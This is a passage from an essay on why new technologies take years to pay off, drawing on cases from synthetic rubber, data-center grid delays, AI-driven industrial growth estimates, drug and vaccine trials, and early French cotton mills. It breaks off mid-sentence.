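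Atkeson and Kehoe's main conclusion, though, is that transitions are this slow only when people have built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology before the new one arrives. They therefore doubt that the history of electrification is a good guide to computers or other later technologies.

The evidence for the learning process is indirect. A plant may grow with age because it finds more customers or cheaper credit, not only because its staff become more skilled. Fiszbein and colleagues' finding that electricity raised labor productivity quickly also fits poorly with a long period of learning inside each plant. But if the model is right, some of the delay comes from missing knowledge. In the example, a new plant whose staff knew from the start what they would otherwise learn in ten years would have a productivity of about 1.1 instead of 0.78. It would be more productive than the old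 plant immediately, so owners would have much more reason to switch.

### Why production takes years to expand

Even if every owner wanted to replace old machines immediately, manufacturers would need time to make enough new ones. The production ramp is the growth of output from the first units to the quantity needed to meet demand. Its length depends on how long factories take to build and how much their suppliers can deliver.

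Suppose an industry has 1,000 machines and its suppliers build 40 replacements a year. A better design then makes 600 of the old machines worth replacing. At their current rate, the suppliers would need 15 years to fill the orders. They could do it in three years by expanding to 200 machines a year, but orders would then fall back to 40 or fewer a year, leaving at least four-fifths of their capacity idle. A cautious supplier will therefore expand less and let customers wait.

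The supplier's new factory also needs machines, and the firms that make those have their own limits. For example, according to Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency*, advanced gas turbines for power stations are currently sold out years in advance because few foundries can make the superalloys, coatings and single-crystal blades for their hottest parts. A turbine company that doubled its assembly lines still couldn't ship more turbines unless it also got more blades.

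Better knowledge would help at some of these points. If more foundries knew how to cast single-crystal blades, turbine makers would have more suppliers, though those foundries would still need furnaces and buildings.

### How quickly the United States scaled up synthetic rubber

The American synthetic rubber program of the Second World War gives a good idea of how quickly production can ramp up. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. German chemists had already developed a general-purpose substitute from butadiene and styrene, so American engineers started with a largely known process. They called the product GR-S, for "government rubber" made with styrene.

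American companies had also done some planning, and in August 1940 they brought federal officials preliminary designs for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year. Large-scale construction had to wait until the country was at war. The new program produced its first synthetic rubber in May 1942, according to Time's *Rubber toward a triumph*. That August President Roosevelt appointed a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch, and its *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) reached Congress on September 10. The committee warned that without immediate action the country would face "both a military and a civilian collapse," as quoted in American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*.

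The output figures come from the Polymer Science Learning Center (PSLC).

| Year | GR-S produced (tons) | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | n/a |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

So production went from almost nothing to most of its wartime peak in about two years, though output in the first full year probably fell short of the plan. Time's *The Die Is Cast* reports that the 1942 plan was to make 275,000 to 325,000 tons of all synthetic rubbers in 1943, and to have enough capacity by the end of that year to make 800,000 tons in 1944. Specialty rubbers were to account for 100,000 tons of that capacity, leaving 700,000 tons, or seven-eighths, for GR-S. If GR-S had the same share of the 1943 plan, its target was at least 240,000 tons, and the plants made about three-quarters of that. In 1944 their output was 96% of planned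 capacity.

Part of the speed came from freezing the design. Time credits Michael Madigan, an engineer working for the War Department, with pushing through a policy of no more changes in technology in the summer of 1942. Every improvement would have meant new drawings and new orders for parts. Officials also accepted an expensive process, making butadiene from alcohol rather than petroleum, because its plants could start early. Those plants supplied nearly two-thirds of the butadiene in 1944. New knowledge is therefore most useful before construction starts. Repeated design improvements during construction could even delay the first useful output.

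Congress also put \$45 million into a program based largely on guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. The program came too late to help because guayule takes several years to grow, and priority orders could not make it grow faster.

The wartime rubber program had advantages that most efforts to expand production lack. The government paid for the plants and wanted everything they could make, so companies did not have to worry about idle capacity after the war. (Governments later took a similar approach to vaccine factories during the Covid-19 pandemic.) The program could also take steel, equipment and engineers from less urgent projects. Its two-year ramp-up is therefore a reasonable estimate for one large product given national priority, but not for an economy trying to expand every industry at once.

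### Data centers waiting for the grid

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, show how production ramps up in 2026 without wartime powers. Money is not the main obstacle. Citing the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s World Energy Outlook from November, Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that investors will spend \$4 trillion on data centers by 2030. Just 93 large "AI factories" will have a capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of Great Britain.

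Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA expects them to use about 1,000 a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. That is growth of about 16% a year. By the turnover formula, half of all capacity would then be new in under five years, even if nobody retired any old data centers. Old equipment is therefore hardly an obstacle here, and the delay comes almost entirely from building new capacity.

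Morales reports that the IEA found power production and distribution are barely keeping up with the growth of data centers. In several major markets, the announced data centers would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *Data centers and AI*. Manufacturers of transformers, cables and switchgear (the equipment that switches and protects circuits) already have full order books. Developers will probably not build every announced project, so the plans may overstate the shortage. But Global Issues reports that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe gave a similar warning in September, finding that in many regions companies are building data centers much faster than the grids that supply them.

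O'Sullivan also gives the lead times below. The article does not attribute them to the IEA or any other body, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What has to happen | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building a data center | 2 to 3 years |
| Building a high-voltage line or substation | About twice as long |
| Carrying out a grid expansion plan | 10 to 15 years |
| Delivery of a power transformer, formerly | 6 to 12 months |
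| Delivery of a power transformer, now | 2 to 4 years, and up to 5 for the largest |

If construction of a data center and its substation starts on the same day, the data center may be finished in two and a half years and then sit without power for another two and a half. An AI that designed the building in a week or halved its construction time would not get it running any sooner, because the opening date depends on the substation.

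Some companies try to avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas. They then have to wait for turbines, whose makers rely on a few foundries. According to Lightwave, the IEA therefore doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for large projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centers by 2030. O'Sullivan puts total new data center capacity expected by then at 120 gigawatts, so on-site gas could supply roughly 13% to 23% of it.

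Engineers could reduce the need for connections more easily than speed them up. If new chips did twice as many calculations per unit of electricity, a data center could do twice the work on the same connection. Better knowledge can get around a physical limit in this way, although the owners would probably still want a larger connection.

### Whether robots could shorten the doubling time

People do nearly all of this building, so the number of electricians and foundry workers limits how fast it can go. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI and robots could remove this limit and make industry grow far faster than it ever has. They expect this to happen in three stages.

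AI would begin by directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. *The Industrial Explosion* attributes about a doubling to more productive workers, a tripling to better-run organizations and a further doubling to having more people in manual jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10. They base the first doubling partly on their estimate that top manual workers are two to six times as productive as average ones.

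Robots would then replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and AI that could do all mental work, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Very small machines would eventually build things even faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles every week.

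Binder (2026) reaches a similar annual figure by a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. The paper uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast the American economy could reproduce its own equipment if labor were free. The agreement gives the argument some support, but both estimates assume that AI can already do all the mental work humans do.

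A simple equation shows why construction time matters so much to such estimates. Suppose a dollar's worth of equipment makes $a$ dollars' worth of new equipment each year, all of it goes into expansion, and it takes $L$ years to enter service. The growth rate $g$ then satisfies

$$g+d = a\,e^{-gL}$$

where $d$ is the retirement rate. The factor $e^{-gL}$ appears because the equipment that starts work today came from an industry that was smaller $L$ years ago. With $d$ at 4%, equipment has to make 73% of its own value each year to double the stock in one year without any construction time. Keeping that figure and adding construction time gives these results:

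| Time to build and install | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 years | 3.3 years |

If everything took as long to build as a substation does now, the stock of even very productive equipment would double only about every three years, though that would still be extraordinary by historical standards. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, suggests that a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A power line that takes three months to build and lasts five years would be a poor investment today, but a good one if the economy were doubling every year.

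One reason to doubt the speed is that the tenfold estimate seems to leave too little room for equipment shortages. Doubling both the productivity and the number of manual workers gives four times as much effective labor, but those workers would have to share the existing machines at first. In a standard economic model where labor has a weight of 60%, four times the labor raises output by a factor of $4^{0.6}$, or about 2.3. With the tripling from better organizations, output would rise about 7 times rather than 12, and the rest of the increase would have to wait for new machines.

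Synthetic rubber output grew 49-fold in a year, but the rubber plants were a small part of the economy and drew on the rest of it for steel and labor. Doubling every industry each year would be harder because each would have to get its materials from suppliers that were also trying to double. The slowest essential supplier would limit how fast the others could grow. Mines and power lines seem like plausible bottlenecks.

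Regulation and natural resources could also slow growth. Binder argues that the roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation, that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and that competition would make it difficult for any country to choose slower growth. The last point is plausible for rival states. But companies are already competing intensely to build data centers, and the IEA still expects the industry's electricity use to take about five years to double. This is not a direct test, because today's industry lacks the free labor in Binder's scenario, but some of the delay comes from permits and planning rather than a lack of workers.

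Other critics think the estimates are too low. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader questioned treating the reproduction speed of living things as an upper limit for robots, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. Another passed on researcher David Manheim's objection that the best workers may be many times better than the average, in which case AI direction could raise output by more than Davidson and Hadshar allow. Manheim's objection is more convincing for jobs where output depends on skill than for jobs where the worker is waiting for a machine or a delivery.

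## Testing and approval of drugs and vaccines

New medicines need factories too, but most of the wait for them comes from testing. Medicine is probably the clearest test of sorting delays into informational, physical and social causes, because developers and regulators record when each stage begins and ends. For example, companies know when the first volunteer took a new drug, whereas nobody recorded when mill owners understood unit drive.

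Medicine also shows a weakness of the full-knowledge test. The test counts nearly all the years of testing as informational, because nobody would have needed the trials if everyone had known at the start whether the drug worked. But researchers usually have to use a drug to learn whether it works, just as some machines' failures appeared only on the factory floor. A more useful question is what takes up the time in each stage, and whether a good prediction could have replaced any of it.

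### How long each stage takes

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, and the one they choose to develop is called the candidate. Researchers test the candidate in cells and animals, which is called preclinical work. In the United States, the company then files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and trials in people can begin 30 days later unless the agency objects.

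The descriptions of the three trial phases below follow *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*. The durations come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and are for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020. The chances of approval come from *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* and apply only to cell and gene therapies.

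| Stage | What it involves | Average time | Chance of approval on entering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | A few people, generally healthy, take rising doses to test safety | 2.3 years | 10.8% |
| Phase 2 | A small group of patients, to choose a dose and look for a benefit | 3.6 years | 16.0% |
| Phase 3 | A larger group of patients at the chosen dose | 3.3 years | 44.1% |
| Review | Regulators examine the results | 1.3 years | n/a |

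Review takes an eighth of the 10.5-year total. Dividing the chance of approval from the start of one phase by the chance from the start of the next gives the chance of passing the first of the two. About 68% of these therapies pass Phase 1 (10.8/16.0), but only 36% pass Phase 2 (16.0/44.1), where researchers first look for a benefit in patients. The overall chance is similar for drugs of all kinds. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts their chance of approval from Phase 1 at about 10%.

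These averages leave out the time before Phase 1, which can be longer than the trials. *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, John Ioannidis and colleagues, traced a pool of important medical interventions back to their origins, a method described in *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008). The median time from the first description of a discovery to its first very highly cited clinical study was 24 years, and the middle half of the interventions took between 14 and 44 years. If the three trial phases took about nine years then, as they do now, about 15 years typically passed before the first trial or between trials.

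That figure describes only discoveries that became important treatments. *Translation frustration* (Elliott, 2004) reports that Ioannidis had also followed up more than 100 promising findings from leading journals 20 to 25 years after publication, and that only five had led to a license for clinical use. Some of the others may have needed more time, but most were probably never going to work.

### Two days of design in an eleven-month project

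Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is the clearest case for separating design from testing. It uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to get the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognize. The dates up to the first dose come from Gigafact, and the start date of Phase 3 comes from The New York Times' *How Moderna's Covid-19 Vaccine Works* (2020).

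| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since previous step | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | n/a | n/a |
| January 13 | Moderna finishes the design | 2 | 0.6% |
| February 7 | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 25 | 7% |
| February 24 | Moderna ships the batch | 17 | 5% |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives a dose | 21 | 6% |
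| July 27 | Phase 3 begins | 133 | 39% |
| December 18 | FDA authorizes emergency use | 144 | 42% |

Design took two of the 342 days, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. The trials and their review took 81%. People still had to wait for doses after authorization. The United States missed its goal of giving 20 million people a first dose by December 31, according to AJMC's *A Timeline of COVID-19 Developments in 2020*, and supplying the whole world took much longer.

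The design was quick only because researchers had already spent decades on the parts. In 1990 a team showed that mouse muscle would make a protein from injected mRNA. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 that altering one of mRNA's building blocks largely stopped it from triggering inflammation. Other researchers developed fatty particles that could carry mRNA into cells. By 2017 structural biologists had found two small changes that hold a coronavirus's spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Moderna had also tested other mRNA vaccines in people, and just before the pandemic it hoped to bring its first one to market within a few years, according to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*.

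If we count from 1990 instead of January 2020, research before the pandemic accounts for about 97% of the wait for an mRNA vaccine. Not all of those 30 years went into solving technical problems, since for long periods few people worked on mRNA vaccines and funding was scarce. Faster research could still plausibly have brought the technology forward by years, though it could hardly have shortened the work of 2020.

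Skipping most of the eleven months and going straight to building factories would have required knowing in January that the vaccine was safe and effective, and nobody could have been confident of that from the design alone. The German company CureVac also put mRNA for a stabilized spike into fatty particles, but its vaccine was only 48% effective in its main trial, compared with 94% for Moderna's. Many researchers suspect this was because CureVac had not altered the building blocks of its mRNA, but that was much less clear before the trial.

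### How the trials became so short

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went from first dose to authorization in 277 days, about a fourteenth of the usual 10.5 years. The speed came from the company and the government overlapping steps that normally follow one another, not from AI. According to Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna Timeline*, Moderna made a deal on May 1, 2020, with the manufacturer Lonza, aiming for up to a billion doses a year. The FDA cleared Phase 2 on May 12. Both came before Moderna announced the first interim results from Phase 1, on May 18.

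The pandemic itself also shortened Phase 3. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease to show a difference between the vaccine and a placebo. If the vaccine works well, nearly all the cases occur in the placebo group, so the time needed is roughly

$$t = \frac{E}{N\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the number of cases required, $N$ is the number of people on placebo and $\lambda$ is the share of them who fall ill each month. With 15,000 people on placebo and 150 cases required, a trial takes two months if 0.5% fall ill each month, and 20 months if 0.05% do. A developer can recruit more people, but has no control over how fast a disease spreads. A trial of the same vaccine in a quiet year would have taken much longer, however good the design.

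Building factories early was another way to save time. Companies normally wait for trial results before they build large plants, because a failed vaccine would leave them with equipment they could not use. (Pfizer hesitated over its penicillin tanks for a similar reason.) Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) argue in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that governments should pay for capacity before the results are in. They estimate that raising the world's capacity in January 2021 from two billion to three billion courses a year was worth \$1.75 trillion to society. At \$15 a dose, vaccine makers would have earned about \$30 billion in extra revenue, less than 2% of that value. A company guided only by profit would therefore build far too little capacity.

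The way governments pay for vaccine plants also affects how much they spend. Suppose a plant costs \$500 million and a company's vaccine has a 25% chance of success. If the government pays only for vaccines that succeed, the company needs a payment of at least \$2 billion to break even on average. Another company with an 80% chance needs only \$625 million, but a government that can't tell the two apart has to offer both \$2 billion. Paying for the plants directly costs \$500 million each, whatever the odds. Ahuja and colleagues recommend covering most of that cost and adding a reward for speed. Companies would pay the rest, so those with no real chance would stay away.

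Their model compares what governments did with what it recommended in August 2020.

| | Capacity built before approval (billion courses) | Expected end of vaccination | Benefit over building none early |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, none | 0 | October 2021 | n/a |
| United States, actual | 0.45 | July 2021 | \$390 billion |
| United States, recommended | 1.05 | March 2021 | \$557 billion |
| World, none | 0 | September 2022 | n/a |
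| World, actual | 3.75 | June 2022 | \$1.6 trillion |
| World, recommended | 7.12 | October 2021 | \$2.7 trillion |

So spending more on factories in 2020 might have saved the world eight months, without any new knowledge about vaccines. The dates are forecasts from early 2021, and the larger program may not have been feasible. Many experts thought there were hard limits on how fast suppliers could expand. If so, extra orders would partly have changed which countries got vaccines first. But Ahuja and colleagues point out that capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded the early forecasts, which suggests that supply had room to grow.

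### Rentosertib and the speed of traffic

Unlike the vaccine, rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was not developed in an emergency. AI sped up its discovery, but its trials have run at a more ordinary pace. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. The company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, selecting the candidate in early 2021.

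In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters in those on placebo. Several patients had liver injuries that needed monitoring.

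The difference of 119 milliliters is encouraging, but the three dosing groups and the placebo group each had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could shift an average a lot. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

Insilico went straight from this trial to Phase 3 in China, skipping the larger Phase 2b trial that often comes next, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. The Phase 3 trial is conventional. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) describes a 52-week comparison with a placebo in 320 patients. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the trial on July 7 and planned to enroll the first patient by September.

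If Phase 3 and review take the average 4.6 years, approval would come in early 2031, between 11 and 12 years after work on the target began. The 18 months spent finding the candidate would be about an eighth of that time, and may already be a few years less than older methods would have needed. Even finding a candidate instantly would bring approval forward by only another year and a half. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Clinical Research News that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" after the company reaches a candidate, which takes it 9 to 18 months.

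### Waiting for biology and waiting for paperwork

Each patient in the rentosertib trial takes the drug for one year. At the average pace, recruiting patients, analyzing the results and getting them through review would take about another three and a half years. Other trials have a similar gap. In a combined Phase 2 and 3 trial of drugs for the nerve disease ALS, testing one drug took 37 months, though the randomized comparison followed each patient for only six months (*Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*).

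Drugs also face long waits before the first dose. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports that companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to filing their application. The FDA's own wait is only 30 days. Ethics reviews and contracts with hospitals can then add up to 13 months before the first patient enrolls. In the worst case, the total wait is more than two years.

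Some of the 380 days go into necessary safety tests. But HHS admits that the FDA has not clearly explained what it needs for a first trial, so companies guess and often run months of studies that nobody requires. Focusing on the necessary data could save 6 to 12 months, according to FDA (2026). This delay comes from missing information, but an agency can fix it with a clear web page, without any scientific discovery.

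Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China, according to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). Human bodies respond to drugs at about the same speed in both countries, so most of the 15-month difference must come from how people organize the trials. The 15-month figure probably overstates the typical gap, since "up to two years" describes slow American trials. HHS notes that China's more flexible route for some advanced therapies has drawbacks in oversight and quality control.

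Recruitment is harder to classify. HHS cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, though more than 70% were willing to. Many live far from a trial site, and doctors have little time to find suitable trials for them. These obstacles are mostly social, although software that matches patients to trials could help. For a rare disease, there may not be enough patients.

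In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers meant to shorten its review of selected drugs from 10 to 12 months to one or two. It awarded 22, and 12 of those drugs have won approval, several at least eight months sooner, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Eight months is a large cut in review time but only about 6% of an average 10.5-year path. The program drew scrutiny over whether it favored companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the program, which HHS disputes. The agency had issued no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May.

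Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS launched in June 2026, aims to reduce the earlier delays. The FDA is considering a rule that would require trials with several sites to use a single ethics board, instead of having dozens of boards read the same document. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the agency began a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (Cooley, 2026) argues that these changes address a gap that AI tools inside the FDA could not, because it comes from the process itself.

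Faster procedures also need people to run them. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November after losing many staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). On December 1 it got another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, and some analysts expect it to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Without enough staff or permanent leadership, the agency may struggle to keep reviews as fast as they are, let alone speed them up.

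### What better prediction could shorten

Prediction may save the most time by helping companies choose better candidates, even if no trial gets shorter. Suppose companies start trials of one new candidate a year for some disease, and each has a 10% chance of success. On average, the first success is the tenth candidate, whose trials start nine years after those of the first. If better prediction raises the chance to 20%, the average falls to the fifth candidate, whose trials start after four years, so patients get an effective drug five years sooner. If companies tested several candidates a year, better prediction would save less time, but it would also reduce the money and volunteers used up by failures.

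There is little evidence yet on whether AI can raise success rates that far. Rentosertib is only one drug, and it hasn't finished Phase 3. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, a company that uses AI to plan trials, argues that faster regulation does not make a drug succeed and that companies often design their trials poorly (Bilodeau, 2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*). QuantHealth has an interest in this argument, but the low pass rate in Phase 2 supports the claim about regulation.

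Prediction could also make trials smaller. For the usual standards of evidence, the number of patients needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average benefit and $\sigma$ measures how much patients vary. If lung capacity changes vary by 200 milliliters and a drug adds 50, each group needs 256 patients. A drug that adds 100 needs only 64. A model that predicts how each patient would have done without the drug helps too, because researchers can subtract the prediction and compare what is left. If it accounts for a quarter of the variation, the trial needs a quarter fewer patients. That would shorten recruitment, but patients would still have to take the drug for 52 weeks.

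Trial phases can also be merged. The combined ALS trial took 37 months, about three and a half years less than the 6.7 years typical for a Phase 2 followed by a Phase 3. The US health research agency ARPA-H wants to go further by removing the divisions between phases. Its SURPASS program, announced in September 2026, will fund teams that use computer predictions and analyze results while a trial is still running. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) reports that the program's manager sees no reason not to aim for halving development times. The program is a five-year experiment, and nobody has shown yet that this goal is achievable.

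In February 2026, FDA officials Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally require one large trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two large trials. They acknowledge that two trials give better protection against chance results. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial and about a 0.06% chance of appearing to work in two. But they argue that biologists now understand most drugs well enough before the trial for one to be sufficient.

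Whether they are right depends on how many of the drugs that reach the trial work. The table assumes each trial detects an effective drug 90% of the time.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Approved drugs that do nothing, after one trial | After two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

One trial lets through few useless drugs if half of those tested work, but if only a tenth work, a fifth of approved drugs would be useless. Better prediction would therefore make it safer to require less testing, provided it raises the share of tested drugs that work. Prasad and Makary reply to critics that a badly designed trial misleads however often a company repeats it. That is true, but it is a reason to improve trials rather than to require fewer of them.

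The change may save less time than it appears to. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one saves money without speeding up development. Drugs for cancer and rare diseases were already often approved on a single trial, as AJMC notes, so the main effect would be on drugs for common diseases. The policy is also unsettled. A revised draft guidance in June says that many drugs can rely on one trial, which is weaker than making it the default. In July, Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, backtracked on policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

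Animal tests are probably the easiest to replace. In December 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance that would reduce them for monoclonal antibodies, a well-understood class of drugs. It issued further draft guidance in March 2026 on alternatives such as computer models and human cells. Treatments tailored to a single patient can't be tested in a large trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a February 2026 draft that would let developers of such treatments rely more on a plausible account of how the treatments work.

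Trials that look for rare side effects are much harder to replace. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it in a trial for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If all 320 patients in the rentosertib trial had received the drug, the chance would have been only 27%. A model could flag a risk to the liver in advance, but it would have to be very reliable before regulators accepted its prediction that there was no such risk.

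Drugs for slow diseases take a long time to test because the outcomes take years to appear. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead. In 2001, for example, the FDA approved the leukemia drug imatinib on the basis of blood counts. That worked because the drug's effect was very large and its mechanism was well understood. For a drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years later, researchers would first need an early sign that reliably predicts dementia, and they would have to follow people for many years to confirm it.

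## Trust, skills and the reorganization of work

Rules, such as those for drug approval, are only one social cause of delay. Workers also have to learn new tasks, managers have to reorganize production around them, and customers may not trust the result. Some of what looks like social delay is missing knowledge, because nobody knows yet how people will work with the new technology.

Suppose the electric kiln from the earlier example has to run at night, when power is cheap. The brickworks spends a year trying different shifts before it finds one that keeps the night crew from spoiling the bricks. The foreman then puts off the change for six months because he dislikes it. Amending a law against night work takes another year, and training the crew takes six months. If the owner had known the right shift from the start, the brickworks would have saved the first year but not the other two.

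The owner lacked knowledge of people. An engineer can test a better kiln lining in a laboratory, but the owner can learn whether tired workers will check the temperature at four in the morning only from a real crew or from someone who has managed one. Reluctance can also stem from missing knowledge. If the foreman resists because he fears spoiled bricks, good results elsewhere might persuade him, but they won't help if he just doesn't want to work nights.

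### How French mill owners learned to run a factory

Owners of early French cotton mills had spinning machines before they knew how to organize work around them. British inventors developed three kinds of spinning machine in the 1760s and 1770s, and the first, the spinning jenny, roughly tripled what one worker could spin. Until then women had spun cotton at home. The new machines needed water power and closer supervision, so owners had to bring workers into mills. By 1806 people across France knew of the machines and several workshops there built them, but nobody had a standard plan for a mill.

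Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, used government surveys to compare 340 cotton mills in 1806 with 528 around 1840. They did the same for metalworking and papermaking, which were also adopting new technology but had organized production in plants for centuries.

| | Cotton spinning | Metalworking | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1806 | 1811 | 1794 |
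| Output per worker around 1840, as a multiple of the first survey | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Where productivity grew most | Among the least productive plants | Fairly evenly, slightly more at the top | Fairly evenly |
| Plants that survived to the 1840s | 5% | 38% | 12% |

(Juhász and colleagues give the growth for cotton as 82%, but that is in logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying output per worker by 2.3.)

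In 1806, a cotton mill at the 90th percentile of productivity made 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840, the ratio had fallen to 3.2, because output per worker had grown by a factor of about 3.8 at the 10th percentile and 1.4 at the 90th. If better machines raised output per worker at every mill by roughly as much as it grew at the 90th percentile, about 60% of the average growth came from the disappearance of badly run mills. Most of those mills closed rather than improved, and newcomers opened better ones.

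A mill with several problems could be very unproductive because their effects multiplied. Suppose a mill's productivity is the product of three things: its layout, its power supply and its management of workers. Each counts as 1 if it is right and a half if it is wrong. If owners guess, with even odds on each, an eighth of mills get everything right and are eight times as productive as the eighth that get everything wrong. The average mill reaches only 42% of its potential. Juhász and colleagues use a more general model of this kind to explain the wide range of mill productivity in 1806.

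Mill owners had to arrange the machines so that cotton moved steadily from one to the next, and carry power to every floor. The building had to let in daylight and withstand constant vibration. Cotton dust also burned easily. Floor plans survive for 59 French mills. Those built before 1820 had up to seven floors and ranged from long and narrow to square. Most later mills had about three floors and were about twice as long as wide.

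Managing the workers was a separate problem. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill many people worked on the same flow of cotton, so it was hard to tell who had produced what. Paying for time gave workers less reason to work hard. Some owners paid whole teams, while others hired families and paid each one by the piece. The historian Michael Huberman estimates that efficient methods took two generations to develop. Around 1830 British mills settled on efficiency wages, which are set above the going rate to encourage effort.

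An engineer might have worked out a good floor plan from the size and weight of the machines, but could not have learned from a drawing how people used to setting their own hours would respond to factory discipline.

French owners also had little to copy. The British published manuals on mill practice only in the 1830s, and much of their know-how was tacit, learned through practice and hard to write down. Some British solutions did not suit France anyway. French mills mostly used water power and stood in the countryside, so owners could reduce the danger of fire by building fewer floors.

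Mill owners seem to have mainly lacked knowledge of organization rather than skill with the machines. In 1806, the younger half of the mills, those up to about three years old, were 58% more productive than the rest, and newer machines do not explain the difference. If skill had mattered most, the older mills should have done better. By 1840, younger mills no longer had this advantage. Mills close to a highly productive one also did better in 1806, probably because owners copied their neighbors, but the benefit of being nearby had nearly vanished by 1840.

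The evidence about buildings is stronger than the evidence about management. Juhász and colleagues had no records of how owners managed their workers, so they used strikes as an indirect sign of trouble. Strikes were about 30% more frequent in textiles than in the other two industries, but workers strike for many reasons.

### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Firms spend money working out new routines long before they profit from them. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips and later climbs above its starting point.

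Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 100 chairs a day. For two years, ten of them work out new routines instead, so the factory makes 90. Statisticians count the same hours and fewer chairs, so measured productivity falls by 10%. They do not count the routines, although the owner is paying for them much as he would pay for a machine. Then the ten go back to making chairs, and with the new routines the 100 workers make 115 a day. Some of the extra output is a return on the two years of work, but because statisticians never counted the routines as capital, they record all of it as higher productivity.

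If hours and machines stay constant, the error is

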